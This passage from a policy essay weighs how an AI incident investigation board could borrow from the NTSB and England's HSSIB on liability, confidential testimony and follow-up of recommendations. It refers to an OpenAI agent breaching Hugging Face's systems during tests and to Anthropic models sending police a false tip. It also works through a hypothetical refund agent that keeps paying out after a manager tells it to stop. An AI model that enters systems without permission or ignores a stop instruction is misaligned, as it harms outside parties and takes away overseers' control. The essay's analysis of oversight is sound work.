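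A rule that covered only "a civil action for damages" would also leave a gap in a case like the breach of Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The rule would probably not keep a board's report out of that case, or out of a prosecution.

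### England's protected disclosures

England offers much stronger protection. Its Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) examines risks to patients across the health service, and the law forbids it from assessing blame or liability. It became an independent statutory body in October 2023, taking over national investigations from an organisation founded in 2017.

Under the Health and Care Act 2022, HSSIB can enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. But it must keep most of what it gathers confidential, including what staff say in interviews, and unlawful disclosure is a criminal offence. Courts, employment tribunals and professional regulators generally can't use its final reports as evidence. Anyone who wants to use the protected material or a report in a case must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.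 HSSIB may also disclose information to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety.

The law protects what a witness tells HSSIB, but not evidence that existed before the witness spoke. Suppose a nurse tells HSSIB that she skipped a check because the ward was short-staffed and everyone skipped it. HSSIB can report, without naming her, that staff routinely skipped the check. The patient's lawyer can still request the hospital's rotas and the patient's records from the hospital.

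HSSIB's predecessor planned for up to 30 national investigations a year, while health service staff reported more than two million patient-safety incidents annually. HSSIB concentrates on problems that many hospitals share, so most injured patients will never have an HSSIB investigation of their own case and will depend on the hospital's inquiry, a complaint or a lawsuit.

Its future as a separate body is also in doubt. In July 2025, Penny Dash's review of patient-safety organisations recommended moving the body's work into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates English hospitals. The government accepted this, though the move requires legislation. That legislation could preserve confidentiality, but the nurse might still worry about talking to an organisation that can take action against her employer.

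HSSIB shows that one law can combine compulsory powers with confidential interviews. It is harder to show that confidentiality makes people more honest, because nobody knows what the same witnesses would have said without it.

### Hawley's argument for liability

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that the law should treat AI agents like other products, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He said a company that makes an agent recklessly should pay if the agent crashes a hospital's emergency department or shuts down a bank.

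He argues that liability would change what developers do before an incident. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his prediction that developers would probably give "a little bit more attention" to training their agents if they knew they would be liable for the agents' actions. This is plausible. OpenAI let its cyber tests resume two days after staff took the compromised software store offline. A manager who expected to pay for any damage outside the company might have waited longer, while a safety recommendation would have come too late to influence that decision.

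Hawley's plan would also make users liable for deploying an agent recklessly. This matters because thousands of deployers decide what agents may do. A retailer that could lose a lawsuit would have a reason to check its refund tool before connecting it to a payment system. But neither the retailer nor the developer would want to be the first to admit a mistake. Mineta's balance might help, since each would look for evidence against the other. However, only the developer could test earlier versions of the model.

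Some witnesses and senators were more concerned about how little the public knows. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that many incidents never become public. Chris Painter, METR's president, urged companies and the government to share more about incidents and about how well safeguards work (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Victims have a more immediate need for this information. A hospital can't repair its systems, warn its patients or claim compensation if it doesn't know what an agent did, and the developer may hold the only complete record.

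The NTSB excludes victims' representatives from its investigations. O'Reilly complained, Salon reports, that this gives manufacturers and airlines an advantage because their people learn the facts first. Lebow replied that letting lawyers in would encourage a rush to sign up clients, and that families lack the technical expertise. According to Kahl, RAND suggested a compromise in which people outside the investigation could ask the NTSB to reconsider if a lawsuit produced new evidence. An AI board could adopt this compromise and also give victims the factual record as soon as the developer receives it.

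How much liability discourages candour depends on what a plaintiff has to prove. Under Hawley's written proposal, liability depends on whether a company was reckless, and under his criminal provisions it depends on what the company knew. Those rules give a company a strong reason to hide an engineer's earlier warning. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

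Strict liability could therefore fit better with a safety investigation. The victim would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm, but the company would gain less by hiding what its staff had known. It would still have a reason to hide a warning that managers had ignored, because the warning could lead to punitive damages, a prosecution or lost customers. Strict liability might also make a careful company pay for an accident it could not reasonably have prevented. Ohm would limit strict liability to serious harm, which would exclude the wrong refund and perhaps the breach of Hugging Face.

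### Publishing the facts and protecting testimony

Both sides can have most of what they want if the law treats different kinds of evidence differently. American aviation has kept product-liability suits alongside no-fault investigations for decades, though this has not removed the tension. According to Elias, RAND found that concern about the party system had grown as the possible losses from a major crash increased. The last column of the table gives a suggested rule for AI that combines American openness about facts with English protection for witnesses.

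| Evidence | NTSB | HSSIB | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline, relevant logs and test results | Usually public; lawyers may use the factual reports | Relevant facts in the report; other material protected | Public, without private data or dangerous details; usable in court |
| Conclusion about the cause | Public; barred from damages suits | Public; generally barred from legal and disciplinary cases | Public; barred from lawsuits and prosecutions |
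| Interviews with staff | Often public | Protected unless the High Court orders disclosure | Protected, except for deliberate lies or a continuing danger |
| Documents from before the incident | Company may have to produce them in a lawsuit | Hospital may have to produce them | Company may have to produce them |

In the Hugging Face case, this rule would have made public that an alert on 27 June led staff to an agent run, which they allowed to continue. Hugging Face could have used that fact in a lawsuit. The on-call engineer might have told investigators that she had seen many similar alerts, or that she thought another team was dealing with this one, and her explanation would have been confidential. If the board had found that on-call staff lacked clear authority to stop a run, it could have reported this without attributing it to her. If she had given the same explanation in a message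 on 27 June, a court could still have obtained that message.

An AI agent's written reasoning should count as a log. A promise of confidentiality can't make reasoning the agent has already written more candid, so the only good reason to withhold any of it is that it contains users' private information, trade secrets or instructions that would help someone repeat an attack.

Test results would cause more arguments. Suppose investigators rerun the retailer's refund request 400 times with the date written as 10/08, and the agent pays 380 times. When they write out the month, it pays three times. Those numbers are facts, and a jury that saw them would hardly need the board's opinion that the date format caused the error. Protecting the board's conclusion would then help the companies little, but it would matter more when the tests were ambiguous and the board had to weigh several causes.

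A developer could also abuse the protection by telling investigators everything in interviews and then claiming that the information was confidential. Legislators would have to specify that giving a fact to the board does not make it confidential if the company also has it in another form. Some victims would still be worse off. If the only proof of recklessness was an engineer's unrecorded memory, and she told only the board, a victim's lawyer would have to question her separately and might not get the same answer.

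That loss seems acceptable if the interviews prevent later incidents and victims can get the logs. If the developer had deleted the logs, the loss would be hard to justify, and a court should be able to order disclosure of the interviews, as the High Court can in England.

### What evidence would settle the disputes

A trial could test whether ties to industry bias an investigation. Organisers could take past incidents whose causes are known, remove the names, and give the same evidence to four teams: the developer's own engineers, a rival's engineers, academics, and a mixed team under a neutral leader. If the developer's team blamed the test set-up or the deployer much more often than the others did, a board would have good reason to limit developers to supplying facts. If the academics missed faults that both companies' engineers found, excluding industry would do more harm than good.

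Real cases could provide further evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's four breaches will let readers compare an outside account with the company's own. Over several years, anyone could check whether developers stop inviting reviewers who criticise them. For a public board, the useful records would be its staff's drafts, its members' changes to those drafts, and the reasons for any removal.

Researchers could study candour by adding interviews to a trial with planted faults. They would tell half the engineers that their statements were confidential, and the other half that a mock plaintiff could use them. They would count how many in each group volunteered a relevant mistake that the logs did not show. Participants in an exercise risk much less than engineers facing a real lawsuit, so a small difference would not prove that protection is useless. Researchers may get a better test in England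 if HSSIB moves into the regulator, because they could compare how many staff agree to speak, and how much they disclose, before and after the move.

Testing Hawley's claim requires a different measure. If Congress or a state made companies liable, the number of reported incidents might fall because agents had become safer or because companies were reporting less. To find out which, an auditor could search random samples of logs from before and after the law took effect, both at companies it covers and at companies it doesn't. Liability would have made companies more careful if the audited rate of incidents fell, and less candid if only the reported rate fell.

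## Whether findings would change the rules

An AI investigation board would have to persuade someone to change a model, a setting or a rule before an audit of logs could show whether agents had become safer. The US National Transportation Safety Board has relied on persuasion since 1967, so its record is the best guide to what an AI board could achieve without the power to order changes.

### From recommendation to closure

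The NTSB may issue a recommendation at any point in an investigation. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the recommendation is urgent, and to explain what they will do and by when. A private company can ignore that request, but federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to state in writing within 90 days whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with reasons for any refusal.

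If the recipient plans to carry out the recommendation, the NTSB then classifies the response as acceptable and keeps the recommendation "open". It classifies the response as unacceptable if the recipient disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or moves too slowly. Recipients should send updates at least once a year, and most recommendations take several years to close.

The NTSB can close a recommendation that has not succeeded. Its *Status Explanation* allows closure when the recipient did what the Board asked or met the same aim another way. It also allows closure when the recipient convinced the Board that the recommendation was wrong, when later events made it irrelevant, or when further argument seemed pointless.

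In September 2022 a de Havilland Otter seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. Part of the mechanism that trims its tail had come apart, and a lock ring was missing. On the NTSB's recommendation, the manufacturer changed its manual to require a new lock ring whenever mechanics disassemble the part, and warned every operator about unapproved seals that made the part harder to assemble. The NTSB judged the manufacturer's response acceptable and closed the recommendations in April 2026.

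In 2019 the NTSB said that recipients act favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations on average. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* now gives counts but no overall rate. In 2025 the agency issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed nine as unacceptable. Acceptable closures made up 88% of those 76, but this excludes recommendations closed for other reasons and the 1,143 still open at the end of September 2025. The NTSB also counts each recommendation it issues once, however many organisations receive it, but counts closures separately for each recipient.

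The 80% figure is probably cumulative. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate for every year from 1988 to 2008, all between 80.5% and 82.5%. Rates calculated separately for each year would almost certainly have varied more.

An average can also hide a recipient that is reluctant to adopt recommendations. The Arnolt Center's journalistic investigation *Up in the Air* examined the aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000 and found that the NTSB had either closed nearly a quarter of them after judging the FAA's response unacceptable or replaced them with new recommendations after another crash.

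A recommendation can count as accepted even if its recipient did very little. After an anchor struck an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging operators to adopt safety management systems. The regulator issued it in March 2025, and the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists the recommendation as adopted. That status does not depend on whether any operator followed the advice.

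### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was about 100 feet above its 200-foot limit. But the NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from aeroplanes, and for failing to act on earlier warnings.

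CBS News' *NTSB finds a series of "systemic failures" led to D.C. midair crash* describes several of those warnings. After a near collision in 2013, the FAA rejected recommendations to move helicopters away from the airport. It also refused to add helicopter route details to pilots' charts. The Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, compared the crash with a 1969 collision in Indiana that killed 83 people. That appears to be the collision whose report FAA officials tried to revise in 1970.

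The NTSB had also been asking since 2008 for a cockpit warning system called ADS-B In, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). Most aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position using ADS-B Out. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and can alert a crew to nearby traffic. The NTSB's simulations suggested that ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

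In March 2025 the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. In January 2026 the FAA made the separation of helicopters and aeroplanes there permanent. The Board adopted its final report later that month, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to the NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026).

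The FAA was slower to deal with the rest. On 14 September the NTSB judged 11 of the agency's 33 replies unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not told the Board whether it intended to require ADS-B In. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could impose the requirement without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The agency pointed to a directive to keep aeroplanes and helicopters apart and to its reviews of helicopter routes, which it had finished in four cities and was carrying out in six others.

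Congress had two competing bills. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act unanimously in December 2025. The act would make operators fit ADS-B In by the end of 2031, according to Boursorama's *L'armée américaine accepte de reporter la reprise des vols d'hélicoptères*. In the House, it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. The House's own bill, the ALERT Act, originally had no ADS-B In requirement, as the NTSB pointed out in a comparison of the two bills. Its sponsors then met the agency and revised the text. The NTSB said the new version would address its recommendations, and the House passed the bill 396 to 10 in April.

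On 17 November negotiators agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft. They had no bill text yet and had not agreed on military aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. The Army planned to resume helicopter training near the airport in December, but postponed it after lawmakers and the NTSB raised concerns. It is now considering January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. Neither bill was law in early December.

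Congress is therefore close to requiring something the NTSB first recommended 18 years ago. Non-binding recommendations can lead to a law, but in this case it took 67 deaths, a campaign by bereaved families and a year of dispute between the two chambers. The urgent recommendations fared much better. They concerned the airspace around one airport, whereas an ADS-B In requirement would make aircraft owners across the country buy equipment.

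The case is weaker evidence that the NTSB should have had the power to give orders. The FAA had that power throughout and did not use it. If the NTSB had held it instead, it would have had to weigh the cost of the equipment and might later have had to investigate crashes that its own rules had helped to cause. The NTSB was also judging replies to its own recommendations when it rated 11 of them "unacceptable", and the FAA may have been right about some of those. The other 22 replies don't show that 22 problems were fixed, because the NTSB can accept a reply that only sets out a plan.

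### Who would receive an AI board's recommendations

The NTSB could send its ADS-B In recommendation to the FAA, which has authority over nearly all civil aviation. An AI board would have no equivalent agency to write to, because CISA, the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission each have authority over only part of the field. If a hospital's AI agent gave wrong doses, the board might have to write to a health regulator that had never examined the underlying model.

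Much of the NTSB's work does not depend on a single powerful regulator, though. In the year to 30 September 2025, 56 of its 138 recommendations went to federal agencies, 39 to private companies and 24 to associations. After a gas explosion killed seven workers at a Pennsylvania candy factory in 2023, the NTSB issued 18 new recommendations. The recipients included two federal agencies, every state, six industry and standards bodies, the gas company and the candy maker.

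An AI board could spread its recommendations the same way. But states already have officials who oversee gas pipelines, while few have anyone whose job is to check that a company can stop its AI agent.

### A model that ignores a stop instruction

Suppose an AI board made this finding about the model behind the retailer's refund agent. A manager notices that the agent is paying late claims and types "stop issuing refunds" while the agent is waiting for the payment system to respond. The agent acknowledges the message, but after the payment system responds, the agent pays the next 40 claims. Investigators rerun the situation 1,000 times, and the model keeps issuing refunds in 60 runs. If the model is not waiting for a tool when the instruction arrives, it stops every time.

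The quickest remedy is for the developer to retrain the model, or change the software that serves it, so that a stop message cancels any work in progress. Deployers that always use the newest version would get the update automatically.

But some deployers pin a version, meaning they ask the developer to keep supplying one dated release because a new one might behave differently. A hospital that has spent months testing an assistant has good reason to do this. And if the developer has released the weights, an update won't change the copies people have downloaded. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 deployers use the newest version, 2,000 have pinned an older one and 1,000 run their own copies. The developer could truthfully announce that it had corrected the fault while 3,000 deployers still had it.

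The developer could withdraw the old version, but this might break systems that worked. The update might also fail for some deployers even if it passed the developer's tests, because their agents use different tools and instructions.

The board could therefore also issue a notice asking deployers to change their permissions. The retailer's stop button could cut off the agent's access to the payment tool instead of sending the agent a message, so it would work whether or not the model obeyed. This is the more dependable repair because it works with every version of the model and would work with a future model that had the same fault.

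Getting the notice to the right people is harder. De Havilland could write to every Otter operator, but an AI developer may have only a billing address for each pinned account. That address could belong to a finance department, or to a software vendor whose customers do not know which model their agents use. Nobody has a complete list of the people who downloaded the weights. If half of the 2,000 pinned deployers acted on the notice, and a fifth of the 1,000 others heard about it and acted, 1,800 would remain exposed, and the board would not know who most of them were.

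A new standard, contract term, insurance condition or law could reach some of those deployers without anyone having to identify them first. Each has its own weakness:

- NIST could add a test to its October guidance in which an agent receives a stop instruction while waiting for a tool. But the guidance is voluntary and mostly not meant for deployers.
- A bank could write the same test into its contract with a vendor. The retailer would probably have to wait until the vendor changed its standard terms, and existing contracts might not change until renewal.
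- An insurer could refuse to cover an agent whose stop button only sends a message. But insurers with little data on losses might exclude AI agents altogether, which would leave victims with less chance of compensation and the fault uncorrected.
- Congress could require companies to be able to stop their agents. A law that described this particular fault might be out of date before it took effect, so it would be better to require that stopping works and let an agency update the test.

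The board should publish its notice on the same day as the developer's update. If the developer released the update without explaining the fault, deployers with pinned versions would have no reason to install it quickly.

### What changed after incident reports in 2026

The clearest effect of an AI incident report in 2026 was that Anthropic searched its own test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed its breach. Clubic reported that Anthropic later cut off its models' internet access during tests, after incidents that included the false tip to the Philadelphia police. This policy change was directly linked to an incident, but it followed Anthropic's own inquiry, and no outside body had formally recommended it.

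The links to government policy are less clear. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate reports followed Anthropic's visa disclosure but probably wasn't binding. The October guidance addresses several weaknesses that the Hugging Face reports exposed, but NIST was already working on incident response before the breach, so the reports may have influenced the guidance without prompting it. House members cited METR and Redwood's review in September, but no law had followed by early December.

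Cause and effect are easier to trace in transport because the NTSB records the changes organisations make while it is still investigating. After a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, in May 2025, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for trains approaching the last station from 15 mph to 5 mph. The NTSB counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025, nearly three times the number of recommendations it issued. An AI board might also have much of its effect through changes made during investigations, but it would have to record each change when it happened, or nobody could later tell which ones the investigation had prompted.

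### Remedies for an ignored recommendation

Congress could make an AI board's recommendations harder to ignore without letting the board give orders.

| Remedy | What it would add | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to reply in public | The recipient must accept or refuse, with reasons | The recipient can go on refusing for years |
| Deadlines | The recipient must reply, and report progress, by set dates | A punctual reply may promise very little |
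| Urgent notices | Deployers hear of a danger before the investigation ends | The early diagnosis may be wrong, or may help attackers |
| Automatic referral | A regulator must decide whether to order the change | No agency has general authority over AI, and a regulator may be the one refusing |

Developers and large agent vendors should have a duty to reply in public, which would take little effort. Ford, for example, has promised to consider the NTSB's BlueCruise recommendations seriously, and no law obliges it to do more. Even a refusal would be useful to deployers, because if the retailer read that the developer would not correct the stopping fault, it could immediately change its own stop button.

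The Department of Transportation's 90-day limit for replying to a recommendation makes sense for an agency that may have to write a rule, but it is too long for a hosted model that the developer can change in a week. The board could set a deadline for replying to each recommendation, perhaps three days for an urgent one and a month for the others, and a separate deadline for finishing the work. A short deadline for the work could lead a developer to rush out an update that causes a new fault.

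Urgent notices worked well in the Washington case, where the danger was visible on a map, but with an AI fault investigators may have to choose between warning people early and being sure of the cause. The choice is easy for the stopping fault, because cutting off an agent's access to a tool is a sensible precaution whatever the cause. It is harder when the fault lets people get past a model's safeguards, because a detailed warning would teach criminals how to do it. In that case, the board could privately warn the developer and the most exposed deployers, then publish the details once the fault is fixed.

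Automatic referral would deal with a developer that refused to act on a serious finding. If the board judged the developer's reply unacceptable, the finding would go to a regulator with the power to order changes, which would have to publish a decision within, say, 60 days. This would keep the board out of enforcement, and engineers could still talk to it in confidence as long as the referral contained only its published findings. Congress would first have to give an agency the necessary authority.

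Referring the ADS-B In recommendation to the FAA would have achieved nothing, because the FAA was the agency that had refused it. When a federal agency refuses a recommendation, the case should go to Congress. The NTSB already does something similar. Its annual report to Congress lists the recommendations to the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard that it closed after an unacceptable response.

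### What record would show that findings work

An AI board could publish an acceptance rate like the NTSB's, but a developer could raise it by agreeing to easy recommendations. For the stopping fault, a more useful record would show what share of deployers had the correction after 30, 90 and 365 days. It would count pinned versions and downloaded copies as uncorrected unless evidence showed otherwise.

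The board would also have to repeat its test on the developer's systems and in several deployers' set-ups. The model originally failed to follow the instruction in 6% of runs. If it followed the instruction in every one of 500 new runs, investigators could be 95% confident that the failure rate had fallen below about 0.6%. If even one run failed in a particular vendor's software, they would know to examine that software next.

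The developer might have corrected the fault even without the report. Other firms' behaviour could help show whether the report made a difference. If a rival's model had the same fault for a year and the rival corrected it two weeks after publication, the report was probably the reason.

Near misses would give an earlier signal than serious incidents if everyone counted them the same way. NTSB investigators found that the FAA had no standard definition of a near miss between aircraft, which made it hard to compare airports or track trends. The October guidance at least gives AI developers a common definition of control incidents, although it does not cover errors such as an agent paying the wrong refund.

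The most important figure would be the number of incidents whose cause the board had already explained and asked somebody to correct. If the NTSB kept such a record, every midair collision since 2008 that a cockpit alert could have prevented would count against the response to its ADS-B In recommendation.
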